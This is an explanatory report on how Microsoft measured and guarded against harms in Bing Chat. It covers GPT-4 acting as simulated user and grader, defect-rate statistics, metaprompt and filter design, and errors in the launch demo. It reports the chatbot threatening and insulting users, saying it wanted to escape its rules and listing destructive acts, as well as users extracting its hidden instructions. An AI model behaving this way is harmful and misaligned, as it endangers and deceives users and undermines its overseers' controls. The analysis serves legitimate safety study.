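A red teamer who gets a chatbot to write a slur shows that it can happen, but not how often. The tester's notes could look the same whether the chatbot does it in one attempt out of ten or one out of 100,000. Counting the testers' successes would not show how often it happens in ordinary use, because testers try to cause trouble and most users don't.

Developers need to know how often each problem occurs to decide which to fix first and to check that a fix works. Wallach said on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast that "jumping straight from identification to mitigation doesn't cut it".

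Wallach's team had spent the eight months before the Bing work developing a way to measure unfairness in AI systems, and had tried it on other Microsoft products. Bing Chat was harder to measure because it could discuss any subject, its conversations ran over several turns, and it could cause harms unrelated to unfairness. The team looked at existing public tests, but many lumped different problems together as "bias" or "toxicity" without defining either term. Adapting these tests was often as much work as starting again.

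Some version of the system existed before the launch. Yeung and Goldman (2023), in *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*, reported that Sarah Bird, Microsoft's responsible AI lead, told the audience at the launch event that the OpenAI model had posed as a hostile user and held thousands of potentially harmful conversations with Bing. In April 2023, Microsoft described an "updated" pipeline for harmful content, so it may have added some of the pipeline's features after the February failures.

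The most technical account is *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, October 2023), which describes how Microsoft tests language models and products built on them. Wallach and Bird were among its 17 authors. The framework is not specific to Bing Chat, but its design closely matches the one Microsoft outlined in April.

### Writing the test conversations

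The team had to define each harm before it could count instances of it. Wallach described stereotyping, for example, as generalising about groups of people in a way that upholds unjust social hierarchies. A grader also needs to know which sentences from a chatbot count, and that depends on context. Wallach thought a chatbot must not threaten violence but could describe it when summarising a film's plot.

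The team filled the blanks in its question templates from word lists. A list of 20 groups of people and a list of 10 objections to them, for example, would produce 200 questions. The team could then compare how well the chatbot handled different kinds of prejudice, such as religious and ethnic prejudice.

Other templates told the simulated user how to behave over a whole conversation. In an example from Magooda and colleagues, the model plays "John", a user searching the web with a chatbot called "ZBot". John mentions having read about a topic and asks for more information in later turns. The template's topics include the Champions League schedule and a 2007 Chevrolet pickup. These topics are harmless, but experts can write templates that steer the conversation towards a particular harm.

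Unlike a fixed list of questions, the simulated user can base each message on the chatbot's previous reply. It also needs no access to the system's internals, so Microsoft could test the finished chatbot with its search results, hidden instructions and filters in place.

A simulated user may not behave much like a real one. Magooda and colleagues warned that the model might not reproduce how some groups write, and that the tests would then underestimate the harm to those groups. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, wrote on Twitter after the launch that the team had set the chatbot to try to break itself. He found it less creative than real users and "very nice by default".

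### How GPT-4 graded the transcripts

People could not have read thousands of transcripts every time Microsoft changed the chatbot. In CTech's August 2023 interview *Bird's eye view*, Bird said that expert linguists used a 20-page document to classify hate speech. Microsoft turned the document into instructions for GPT-4, which could label text "almost at human level quality". Staff compared GPT-4's labels with people's and revised the instructions until there was "significant agreement", which Microsoft did not quantify.

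Magooda and colleagues published figures for one kind of harm, ungrounded answers. They gave a model a set of files and told it to answer questions only from them. GPT-4 then read the question, the answer and the files, and scored how well the files supported the answer, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Human graders scored the same 266 examples.

GPT-4 and the people gave the same score in 60% of cases, were within one point of each other in 80.5%, and were within two points in 93.6%. Two graders who picked scores at random would be within two points of each other 76% of the time, so the last figure is less impressive than it looks. In about 17 of the 266 cases the scores were three or four points apart, which means one score indicated that the files largely supported the answer and the other that they largely did not. Magooda and colleagues called the results preliminary and said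 they still needed to find out how often two people would agree. If human experts also match each other only 60% of the time, GPT-4 may be doing as well as an expert.

The wording of the guidelines may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4 was supposed to give a 5 if the answer followed from the files, a 1 if the files showed it to be false, and a score in between if nobody could judge it without more information. Suppose a hotel's web page mentions a pool but gives no opening date, and the chatbot adds that the pool opened in 1987. The answer is ungrounded by Microsoft's definition because the page doesn't support the date, but the guidelines call for a middling score because the page doesn't contradict it either.

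### Can a model grade itself?

GPT-4 wrote Bing Chat's replies and graded them, and according to Bird it also played the user. If GPT-4 fails to detect a subtle stereotype when writing a reply, it may also fail to detect it when grading, and the defect rate will be too low. Magooda and colleagues raised this problem but did not resolve it. They had also seen the opposite error, in which the grader reported a defect and cited parts of the conversation that did not exist as evidence.

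Bird argued at the launch that the model's knowledge of harmful subjects was useful for detecting them. Early testers had found that it could give sophisticated help to someone planning an attack on a school, and a model that can do that can also recognize such a plan. Grading is also probably easier than replying, since the grader has detailed guidelines and the whole transcript, and no user is trying to manipulate it. But this argument works better for attack planning, which is fairly easy to identify, than for prejudice the model learned from its training text.

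GPT-4 sometimes labeled the same transcript differently from one run to the next. Magooda and colleagues therefore ran the grader several times on each transcript, for example five or seven, and took the most common label. If a grader is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a grader that misapplies a guideline will do so on every run, and voting cannot correct that.

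Comparing GPT-4's labels with people's labels is a better check, but the result depends on which people are chosen. Magooda and colleagues pointed out that groups with different experiences suffer different harms and label them differently. GPT-4 could agree well with the average expert and still miss insults that members of one group would notice at once.

Microsoft kept the method, and its 2025 transparency report described much the same pipeline, with one model acting as a hostile user, another as the grader, and human labels used to check accuracy. By then, researchers at its Sociotechnical Alignment Center were also working on ways to test whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to. In 2026, Microsoft reported that the center had found "significant validity gaps" in evaluations where one AI system grades another, and that common approaches could lead to unreliable conclusions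 about safety. The 2026 report gives no figures for these gaps and does not mention the Bing tests, but those tests were an early use of the same approach, and there is little reason to think they avoided its problems.

Microsoft has responded by automating more of the work, though experts are still involved. Its newer software helps define a risk, writes the test questions, labels the results and calculates the rates.

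### From labels to a defect rate

The calculation itself is simple:

defect rate = conversations with a defect ÷ conversations tested

Deciding what counts as a defect is the hard part. Magooda and colleagues gave the example of a scale for violent content from 1 to 10, on which any conversation that scores 7 or more is a defect. Suppose Microsoft runs 1,000 simulated chats and GPT-4 scores 960 of them from 1 to 4, 28 at 5 or 6, and 12 at 7 or above. The defect rate is 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%. With a threshold of 5, the same chats would have a defect rate of 4%, so an outsider can't tell much from the rate without knowing the threshold.

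Chance also affects the result. With 12 defects in 1,000 chats, the long-run rate for chats of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.1%. Suppose Microsoft then adds a filter, runs another 1,000 chats and finds six defects. A difference of six or more would turn up about one time in five even if the filter did nothing, so this result would be only weak evidence that the filter helped. Microsoft would need several thousand chats per version to be confident of an improvement this size, which is one reason to automate the work.

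Microsoft gave no defect rates for Bing Chat in its April 2023 account, and Wallach and Bird gave none in their interviews. Magooda and colleagues reported rates for three language models, but they withheld the models' names and did not say whether any of them ran in Bing.

| Type of defect | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.37% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
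| Hateful or unfair content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Reproducing songs | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Reproducing books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Reproducing news | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Jailbreak: adult content | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Jailbreak: illegal persuasion | 4.1% | 4% | 4% |
| Jailbreak: leaking guidelines | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

Experts designed the tests to bring out harmful replies, so the measured rates, such as about 14% for hateful content, are probably much higher than in ordinary use. Magooda and colleagues said the figures were good for comparing systems on the same tests and for tracking progress, but not for estimating the absolute risk.

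Magooda and colleagues concluded that Models 2 and 3 were less likely than Model 1 to reproduce copyrighted text. This was true for songs and news, but Model 1 did better on books. Models 2 and 3 had identical rates in all three categories, which the researchers took as a hint that their tests might not be sensitive enough to tell the two models apart. They also did not say how many conversations each rate came from, so readers cannot tell which of the small differences are due to chance.

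### What a test with no failures can show

Suppose Microsoft fixes the chatbot and then finds no defects at all in 1,000 chats. The true rate could still be above zero. If each chat has a probability *p* of going wrong, the probability that all *n* chats in a test go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

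Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 1,000 test chats without harm, Microsoft could say with 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful chats was no higher than about 0.3%. At a million chats a day, that could mean up to 3,000 harmful chats a day. To lower that limit to ten a day, Microsoft would need 300,000 test chats without harm.

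This calculation assumes that the grader catches every defect. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.375%, or 3,750 chats a day.

It also assumes that the tests are a random sample of users' chats, which they were not. Suppose only 1% of the million daily chats resemble the tests. Then the limit of 0.3% applies only to those 10,000 chats, of which at most 30 would be harmful. The tests provide no limit for the other 990,000. Most of those would be harmless questions about subjects like recipes and football, but some could go wrong in ways that no test template covered. Magooda and colleagues wrote that a rate of 0% meant only that the system had not appeared to fail any of the current tests.

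### Which harms the tests covered

The harms that Microsoft listed in April 2023 (jailbreaks, harmful content and ungrounded content) did not include hostility towards the user or declarations of love.

The measurements of harmful content might have detected some of the hostility, such as a threat of violence, but they were less likely to detect the rest. In a long chat described in Arab News' *Is Bing too belligerent*, the chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods, and mocked the reporter's height, face and teeth. Most of this was neither violent nor sexual, and a guideline about prejudice against groups would not obviously cover insults about one person's appearance. The simulated user would also have had to provoke such replies. The chatbot became hostile to the reporter during an argument about its own mistakes,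 and a template designed to bring out racism or violence might never lead to that kind of argument.

Microsoft could have written a guideline for hostility, but it had not decided how human the chatbot should be allowed to seem. When CTech asked about Sydney six months after the launch, Bird said Microsoft was still working with researchers and linguists on when behaving "in a humanlike way" went too far. GPT-4 therefore had no rule for which emotional replies to count as defects.

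The tests could have included long chats more easily, since a simulated user can keep talking for 30 turns without getting tired. Microsoft didn't say in its April account how many turns the simulated chats had, and neither did Magooda and colleagues. If Microsoft copied the typical length of real chats, it would have tested very few long ones. In September 2023, when the limit was 30 turns, Search Engine Roundtable quoted Parakhin as saying "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously". If one chat in 1,000 went past 15 turns, a test of 1,000 chats would include about one chat that long, while a million real chats a day would include about 1,000.

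A defect rate measured on short chats would also be too low for long ones. If every reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a five-turn chat has about a 0.5% chance of containing a harmful reply, and a 30-turn chat has about a 3% chance. Microsoft found that replies got worse as a chat went on, so the true difference would be larger.

Bird told CTech that the technology "was not fully tested until it reached the users". Research supports the view that laboratory tests are not enough. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Wallach, who had helped design the Bing tests, compares AI products to medicines, whose unexpected side effects may appear only once many people take them. It calls for monitoring after release and long-term studies of chatbot users. It also cites a review which found that fewer than 6% of evaluations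 of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of how people and systems interact, so Microsoft's simulated chats were more realistic than most tests of the time. But drug companies also test for side effects before they sell a medicine, and Microsoft could have measured insults and long chats before the launch if it had thought to.

Microsoft has since begun to measure some of the risks it missed. In its 2026 transparency report, it said it had put more emphasis on measuring psychological and social risks and had added tests of AI companionship to its internal platform.

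## How did hidden instructions and filters control each reply?

Microsoft applied two safeguards to every message in Bing Chat: hidden instructions, called the metaprompt, that told the model how to behave, and classifiers that checked the user's text and the model's reply for harmful content. The metaprompt made bad replies less likely but could not rule them out. The classifiers could block a reply only if they detected the harm, and in several cases the user had already begun reading the reply by then.

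### The path of a message

In its April 2023 account, Microsoft gave the example of a user planning an anniversary trip in September who asks which places are within a three-hour flight of London Heathrow. Classifiers would check this message for harmful content, such as hate speech or text that could relate to a crime, and let it through.

Bing then turns the question into searches. A component called Bing Orchestrator coordinates this work, according to Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, a February 2023 post by Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search. Ribas used the name Prometheus for the combination of Bing's search system and OpenAI's model. Prometheus uses the Orchestrator to generate search queries in several rounds, so later searches can build on earlier ones. For the anniversary trip, it might look up weekend destinations near London and then direct flights from Heathrow.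 Users could see some of this process on the screen, in lines that began "Searching for".

Bing sends the model the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and the metaprompt together. In Microsoft's design, the message and conversation show what the user wants, the search results supply facts, and the metaprompt sets the model's behaviour. But all four reach the model as text. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) described the whole conversation as a single document that the model tries to continue.

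In Microsoft's example, the model suggests Bilbao, Copenhagen, Reykjavik and Stockholm, with numbered links to its sources. Prometheus can add ordinary Bing results, such as a weather forecast. Classifiers check both the question and the reply, and if they flag either, Bing can withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. One stock message did all three, beginning "I am sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic" and suggesting that the user try bing.com.

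Microsoft described almost the same process in February 2024, after the chatbot had become Copilot. By then the model could also add detail to an ambiguous message before answering it, and Bing blurred faces in uploaded images before passing them to the model.

### What a metaprompt can and cannot do

Microsoft defined the metaprompt as "a program that serves to guide the system's behavior", but the word "program" is misleading because Bing's metaprompt consisted largely of English sentences. A programmer can write code that cuts off every reply after 500 words, but writing "keep replies under 500 words" in a metaprompt only makes longer replies less likely.

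The reason is that the probability of each next word depends on the whole input:

P(next word | metaprompt, search results, conversation, user's message)

The metaprompt affects the reply, but so does all the other text the model is given. Developers can train a model to give such instructions extra weight. Even then, the instructions only change how likely each reply is, and the conversation can outweigh them if its influence is strong enough.

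McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, demonstrated this with a harmless test on ChatGPT. McGregor asked it never to use the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. When McGregor then typed the first half of an old musical joke that ends with those words, ChatGPT supplied the ending and apologised in the same message. That ending nearly always follows that opening in the training text, and one earlier request was not enough to change the outcome.

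When Kevin Roose of The New York Times asked Bing Chat for its code name, the chatbot replied that the name was confidential, as the metaprompt required. Roose then guessed "Sydney", and it answered, "How did you know that?" People in stories and online discussions often react this way when someone guesses their secret, so the reply was a likely continuation of the conversation, even though it confirmed the name.

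The chatbot could also draw on the metaprompt for things to say. When Roose asked what new ability it would like, it chose seeing images and videos, and explained that its chat box did not support images, which closely matched one of its hidden rules. It later wrote that it wanted to break its rules and "escape the chatbox". Microsoft had included these details to define what the chatbot could do, but a model asked to imagine a frustrated chatbot could present them as reasons for its frustration.

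Microsoft could change the metaprompt without retraining the model, so it could respond quickly to problems during the preview. The metaprompt could also cover matters of judgement that are hard to express in code, such as when a question needs a web search or how formal a reply should be.

The main alternative to written instructions is to change the model itself through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two replies, and developers use those choices to adjust the model. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT this way. The software developer Willison (2023), in *Bing*, suspected that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead, because ChatGPT had been public since November without producing nearly as many bizarre conversations. Willison was guessing from the chatbot's behaviour and the existence of the instructions. A company can use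 both methods, and Microsoft did not say in its April account how much of this training Bing's version of GPT-4 had received.

### The rules that users extracted

During the preview, users got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and sometimes to disregard them. Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, obtained a list of rules on 8 February 2023, the day after the launch. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, independently obtained the same list the next day.

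The match was good evidence that the list was real. A language model can invent a convincing set of instructions, but it is unlikely to invent the same set for several people who ask in different ways. On 14 February, Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, confirmed to The Verge that Liu's list was genuine. BGR quoted Roulston as calling the rules "part of an evolving list of controls".

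This confirmation does not show that the circulated copies are accurate word for word. Willison's published copy, for example, has stray characters where McGregor's has the names of the Chinese and Japanese languages, probably because someone converted a screenshot into text. McGregor's copy lacks a rule about requests for copyrighted material. These differences are small, and the two copies agree on nearly everything else.

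Willison's copy contains 39 rules, not counting the opening line that introduces the code name. They cover the following subjects, among others:

| Subject | What the rules required |
|---|---|
| Identity | Call itself Bing Search, not an assistant, and keep the name Sydney secret |
| Tone | Be positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging; avoid being vague, controversial or off-topic |
| Searching | Search whenever results might help, up to three times per turn, and add no facts of its own if the results are incomplete |
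| Suggestions | Offer short, inoffensive suggestions for the user's next message |
| Refusals | Decline jokes that could hurt a group of people, and creative writing for influential politicians, activists or heads of state |
| Copyright | Summarise a protected book, article or song instead of reproducing it |
| Confidentiality | Decline to reveal or change the rules |

Nine of the 39 rules are about finding and presenting information, and only five come under the heading of safety. Microsoft wrote the safety rules mainly for users who made improper requests. Four apply when a user asks for harmful content, copyrighted text, hurtful jokes or the rules themselves, and the fifth is the ban on creative writing for politicians and similar figures.

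The rule on harmful requests also gave the chatbot alternatives to refusing. It could carry out the task with a disclaimer if the reply would be harmless, summarise search results neutrally, or do a similar but harmless task. This is sensible, since a student asking about extremist propaganda may need an answer, but it left the model to choose among these options and decide which replies were harmful.

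None of the 39 rules told the chatbot not to insult or threaten users, or what to do when a user disagreed with it. The closest were instructions to be positive and to avoid controversy. The safety rules hardly applied to the user who argued with it about the release date of the second *Avatar* film, because that user had made no improper request. Willison suggested, half in jest, that the instruction to be "interesting, entertaining and engaging" might explain the chatbot's strangeness. That instruction may have contributed, but a rule against hostility would not have guaranteed good behaviour, just as the rule about the code name did not keep the name secret.

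The disclosure showed that Microsoft could not rely on the metaprompt to keep information secret, although it exposed no passwords or users' data because the rules contained none. Liu's original method had stopped working by 10 February, but Liu soon found another. Liu doubted that Microsoft had done more than slightly adjust a content filter. The chatbot later called von Hagen a threat after finding his posts about its rules through a web search.

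Almost everything the public knows about the wording of Bing's original instructions comes from the users who extracted them. In April, Microsoft published one sample line from a possible metaprompt, "communicate in the user's language of choice", which closely resembles a rule in the extracted list.

### How filters work, and what their mistakes cost

When a classifier flags a reply, separate software can withhold it, regardless of the metaprompt or how the user phrased the question. Wallach, the research manager who worked on Bing's harm tests, said on Microsoft Research's podcast that filtering had long been the main way to reduce harm from AI systems. Some filters use word lists or fixed rules, while others use classifiers trained on examples. Developers can filter a model's training text, its inputs and its outputs.

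Wallach also said that companies seldom discussed or were open about their filters. Microsoft's April account fits that description. In it, Microsoft listed the kinds of content that concerned it, including self-harm, graphic violence, hate speech and illegal activity, and said that Bing had extra filters for chat, but did not say how often those filters missed harmful text or blocked harmless text.

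Microsoft gave more detail about a similar product for its business customers. *Harms mitigation strategies with Azure AI*, a guide from about early 2024, describes classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm that rate each piece of text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. By default, the filter acts on text rated medium or above, both in the user's message and in the reply. Microsoft used this product in many of its own applications, but did not specify in the guide whether Bing was one of them. It also warned that the classifiers might work less well in languages on which it had not specifically trained and tested them.

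Any such filter needs a threshold, and moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. On a lenient setting, the filter catches 80 of the harmful replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones. On a strict setting, it catches 95 and wrongly blocks 5%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Setting | Harmful replies blocked | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies blocked |
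|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | 99 |
| Strict | 95 | 5 | 495 |

The strict setting blocks 15 more harmful replies than the lenient one, but it also blocks 396 more harmless replies, or about 26 for each extra harmful one. Even on the lenient setting, 99 of the 179 blocked replies are harmless, because the chatbot writes far more harmless replies than harmful ones.

Blocking a harmless reply can do serious harm. Someone who asks how to help a suicidal friend may use the same words as someone looking for a method of suicide, and a filter that blocks both leaves the person trying to help without an answer. A developer might therefore accept many wrongly blocked replies to prevent instructions for violence, but few to prevent swearing. Harm also depends on context, so a classifier that detects violent words may miss a calmly worded threat.

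A classifier also checks only for the kinds of harm its developers have chosen. Microsoft's lists of harms for its filters and tests did not mention hostility towards the user. An ordinary filter for violence, hate or sexual content would probably miss "You have not been a good user", from the argument about *Avatar*. That message stayed on the screen long enough for the user to copy it and post it on Reddit.

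### Replies that appeared and then vanished

In other conversations, Bing showed a reply and then removed it. Roose asked the chatbot, which was playing a dark version of itself, what destructive acts might appeal to it. It began a list that included hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. A stock message about not knowing how to discuss the topic then replaced the list. This happened at least twice more in that conversation, once after the chatbot had written about making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes. Fox News quoted Roose as saying that Microsoft's safety filter "appeared to kick in".

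Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded another case on video. The chatbot threatened to blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted the messages, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023). A report in the AI Incident Database described the text that replaced them as the same kind of stock message Roose had received.

McGregor inferred from Roose's transcript that a separate program was monitoring the conversation and clearing replies that broke safety rules. Microsoft's April account confirms that classifiers checked replies, but its phrase "not returning generated content to the user" does not quite describe removing a reply that the user has already read.

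The likely explanation is that Bing displayed each reply as the model wrote it. If the filter had waited for the complete text, users would have seen an empty box until each long answer was finished. Checking the text as it appeared let Bing seem faster, but the filter had to classify unfinished sentences. A reply that begins "I can" might turn into an offer of help or a threat. Microsoft could have held back each sentence until a classifier had checked it. This would have added a short delay but prevented at least some of the threats from appearing.

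Deleting a reply stops a user from returning to dangerous instructions later, unless the user has saved them. But it does little about a threat, because the user has already read it, and deleting the message may draw more attention to it. Roose told the chatbot that the missing answer was "very interesting" and asked to see it again.

The filter was also inconsistent. When Roose reworded the question about destructive acts, the chatbot wrote a new list that included wiping data from Bing's servers, spreading malware and manipulating users into doing illegal or dangerous things. This list stayed on the screen, though it was much like the one that had vanished. Perhaps the classifier scored it just below the threshold.

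The stock messages may have influenced what the model wrote next. McGregor presumed that Microsoft added them to the conversation history, where the model could not distinguish them from its own words. A recent refusal in the history makes another more likely, so the chatbot would avoid the subject for a while, but the effect would weaken as new messages arrived. Roose's transcript is consistent with this. After the second deletion, the chatbot asked to change the subject and accused Roose of being pushy, but several messages later it was again describing what it could do without its rules.

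The chatbot's explanation for the deletions was that a "safety override" monitored and filtered its output. This was roughly correct, but it is poor evidence of how Microsoft's filters worked, because Roose had used the phrase "safety override" in his question and the model could have written a plausible explanation without any information about the filters.

### Notices, suggested replies and complaints

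Microsoft also used simpler safeguards, such as telling users that they were dealing with an AI system, explaining its limitations and advising them to check the linked sources. New users could click on questions such as "Why won't Bing respond on some topics?" These notices could help someone decide whether to trust an answer about a flight or a medicine, but they could not soften an insulting reply. Some users concluded that the chatbot was sentient despite the notices.

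After each reply, Bing also displayed buttons suggesting the user's next message. A suggestion can steer a conversation towards a harmless topic and saves the user some typing. Microsoft described the suggestions as "pre-written", but the extracted rules required the model to generate them from the conversation so far, so they could go wrong when the conversation did. When the chatbot demanded an apology in the argument about *Avatar*, one of the buttons read "I admit that I was wrong, and I apologize for my behavior".

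Users had to accept a code of conduct, which set out what they could and could not do with the chatbot and the consequences of breaking the rules. They also had to sign in with a Microsoft account, so the company could take action against anyone who misused the system. Microsoft extended Bing's existing "Report a Concern" page to cover text written by the model, and its operations staff reviewed the reports. In April, the company gave no figures for how many reports it had received or how it had dealt with them.

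A complaint could help Microsoft correct a problem that its filters had missed, but only after at least one user had experienced it. The code of conduct addressed misuse, but much of the chatbot's hostility came in conversations where the user had broken no rule.

### How Microsoft's view of hidden instructions developed

By September 2023, Microsoft's researchers openly described the metaprompt as a safeguard that users could get round. Wallach said users had done this with Bing Chat early on. According to Wallach, most products now combined several safeguards in the hope that each would catch different problems. A company could also delay or cancel a product's release if the safeguards were not good enough, Wallach said.

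Combining safeguards helps more when they fail in different situations. Suppose a chatbot without safeguards would write 1,000 harmful replies in a week. If the metaprompt prevents 90% of them, 100 remain, and a filter that catches 80% of those lets 20 through. But if the remaining 100 are mostly insults, because the metaprompt has no rule about insults, and the filter does not detect them either, nearly all 100 will reach users. Bing Chat was probably in this position in February 2023, given the gaps in its rules and filters.

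In the Azure guide, Microsoft described four layers of safeguards: the model's own training, a separate safety system with filters, a layer that included the metaprompt, and the design of what the user sees. Microsoft warned that the model's training was not enough for most applications, because models make mistakes and are open to attack. It also wrote that metaprompts could make a "critical difference".

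The guide's sample instructions appear to be based on Bing's. One tells the model not to reveal or change its rules because they are "confidential and permanent", the same words that had failed to protect Bing's rules a year earlier. The sample rule on harmful content differs more from Bing's, which applied when a user asked for such content and offered the chatbot alternatives. Under the newer version, the model "must not" generate content that could harm someone physically or emotionally, even if a user requests it, so the rule also covers hurtful replies that nobody asked for. Microsoft also advised developers to prepare fixed answers to questions such as "who are you?" so that the model would not improvise a human-like identity.

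Better instructions did not stop Copilot from producing cruel replies. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) described a conversation in which a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot not to use emojis, because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used them repeatedly and then wrote, "I don't care if you live or die." Microsoft said that people had produced such replies by deliberately trying to bypass its safety systems, but neither the instructions nor the filters had stopped this one.

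For some risks, Microsoft has since used checks that work even if the model ignores its instructions. Its 2025 transparency report, for example, described a block on imitated voices in Copilot. Software can compare voices fairly easily, but a filter for cruelty would have to approximate human judgement. Microsoft reported weaknesses in AI graders in 2026, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on such a filter.

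## Did tying answers to search results stop made-up claims?

Bing Chat still made things up when it had search results to work from. Microsoft's launch demonstration included company figures that did not appear in the companies' reports, and in a study of election questions later in 2023, three in ten answers had a factual error. Tying answers to search results, which Microsoft calls grounding, may well have made such errors rarer. But when Microsoft described the method in 2023, it did not give error rates with and without grounding, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

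### How grounding works

Bing turns a message into searches and ranks the pages it finds, giving heavy weight to relevance, quality and credibility, and freshness. It passes text from the top results to the model, with an instruction in the metaprompt to base its answer on that text. Bing then links sentences in the answer to their sources and adds a "Learn more" list below.

A language model's training text ends at a certain date, so it could not report yesterday's football results without a search. Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge*, its post about the first week, that Bing had trouble with live sports scores and other information that changes quickly, even with search.

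A chatbot that bases its answers on search results can still be wrong. A page it uses may be false or out of date, so that even an accurate summary repeats the error. The page may be correct but the model may misread it, for example by taking last year's profit for this year's. Or the model may add a claim that none of the pages contain. Better ranking can reduce the errors that come from bad pages, but it does little to stop the model from misreading a good page or adding to it. In each case the user sees a confidently worded sentence, often followed by a link.

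### What counts as a grounded answer

Microsoft calls an answer grounded if its input sources support the statements in it. Those sources include the search results, Bing's "knowledge base of fact-checked information" and, in a chat, the recent conversation.

Some answers have to be grounded in the conversation. If a user mentions being vegetarian and later asks for a restaurant, the chatbot should rely on what the user said. But the conversation also includes the chatbot's earlier answers. Suppose a museum's website says it opens at 10 o'clock, but the chatbot says nine. The user then asks when to leave their hotel, half an hour away, and the chatbot says 8.30. The first answer is ungrounded because the website contradicts it. The second is grounded by Microsoft's definition because the first supports it, yet the user will arrive an hour early. A count of ungrounded answers would include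 this mistake only once, however many later answers relied on it.

In April 2023, Microsoft acknowledged that the new Bing was weak on calculations, company earnings, exact dates and prices. A small slip makes these answers wrong, whereas a loose paraphrase of a restaurant review may still be fair. The result of a calculation may also not appear in any of the search results, so the model has to work it out. Microsoft based the warning on "early evaluations" but did not say when it had done them. The launch demonstration had already made the weakness with financial figures public.

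### The errors in the launch demonstration

At the launch on 7 February, Mehdi went to the investor relations site of the clothing company Gap and asked Bing for the "key takeaways" from Gap's third-quarter results. He then asked for a table comparing the results with those of Lululemon, another clothing company. "Look how amazing this is", Mehdi told the audience, according to a CNBC story in South Western Times, *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*.

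Six days later, the independent researcher Dmitri Brereton listed mistakes Bing had made in a dkb.blog post, *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). The table below compares some of Bing's figures with the results that Gap Inc. (2022) and lululemon (2022) had published. "Adjusted" figures leave out certain one-off gains and costs.

| Third quarter of 2022 | Bing's figure | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|
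| Gap: net sales | $4.04 billion | $4.04 billion |
| Gap: adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Gap: adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap: adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Gap: cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million |
| Gap: inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion |
| Lululemon: gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon: operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| Lululemon: earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

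Gap's gross margin is a good example of Bing misreading a source. Gap reported a margin of 37.4% before adjustment, but Bing described that as the adjusted figure.

Brereton called the 5.9% operating margin "completely made up", because the number is not in Gap's report. It may instead be a faulty calculation. Gap had an operating income of $186 million on sales of $4,040 million. This included a one-off gain of $83 million from selling a distribution centre and a one-off cost of $53 million related to its Yeezy products. To adjust the income, Gap subtracted the gain and added back the cost:

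Gap's adjusted margin = (186 − 83 + 53) ÷ 4,040 = 3.9%

Adding back the cost without subtracting the gain produces Bing's figure:

(186 + 53) ÷ 4,040 = 5.9%

The match could be a coincidence, and nobody outside Microsoft can check how the model arrived at the number. But if the number came from half an adjustment, this was one of the calculations Microsoft later warned about. A user would have found the error hard to spot because the result looks reasonable.

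The forecast was probably the worst error for an investor. Bing wrote that Gap had reaffirmed its guidance for the year and expected sales to grow by a low double-digit percentage. But Gap had withdrawn its full-year outlook in August, CNBC reported, and was warning that sales in the next quarter could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage.

Brereton exaggerated when writing that Bing had made "all the numbers wrong". Bing correctly gave the sales figures, Lululemon's cash and inventory, and the fall in Gap's merchandise margin, which was 3.7 percentage points after adjustment. Brereton gave the adjusted fall as 4.8 points, which was the figure before adjustment.

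Journalists who corrected the chatbot made similar mistakes. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, gave Lululemon's adjusted operating margin as 19.4%, and CNBC gave its adjusted earnings per share as $1.62. Both figures came from the same quarter of 2021. People also confuse the different versions of a figure that company reports put close together.

The other parts of the demonstration also had problems. Bing listed a short cord and loud noise among the drawbacks of a handheld pet vacuum cleaner, but the article it cited mentioned neither and described a cordless model. Brereton later noted that a version with a cord was on sale under the same name, so Bing may have merged two real products. Even if the claims were true of the corded version, the cited article did not support them.

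CNN found the same faults when it tried Bing itself. Kelly reports in *Microsoft’s Bing AI demo called out for several errors* that the chatbot cited a press release for Meta's fourth-quarter revenue but gave $34.12 billion instead of $32.17 billion, and reported a year-over-year rise when revenue had fallen. It also attributed a cot's "water-resistant mattress pad" to an article that didn't mention one.

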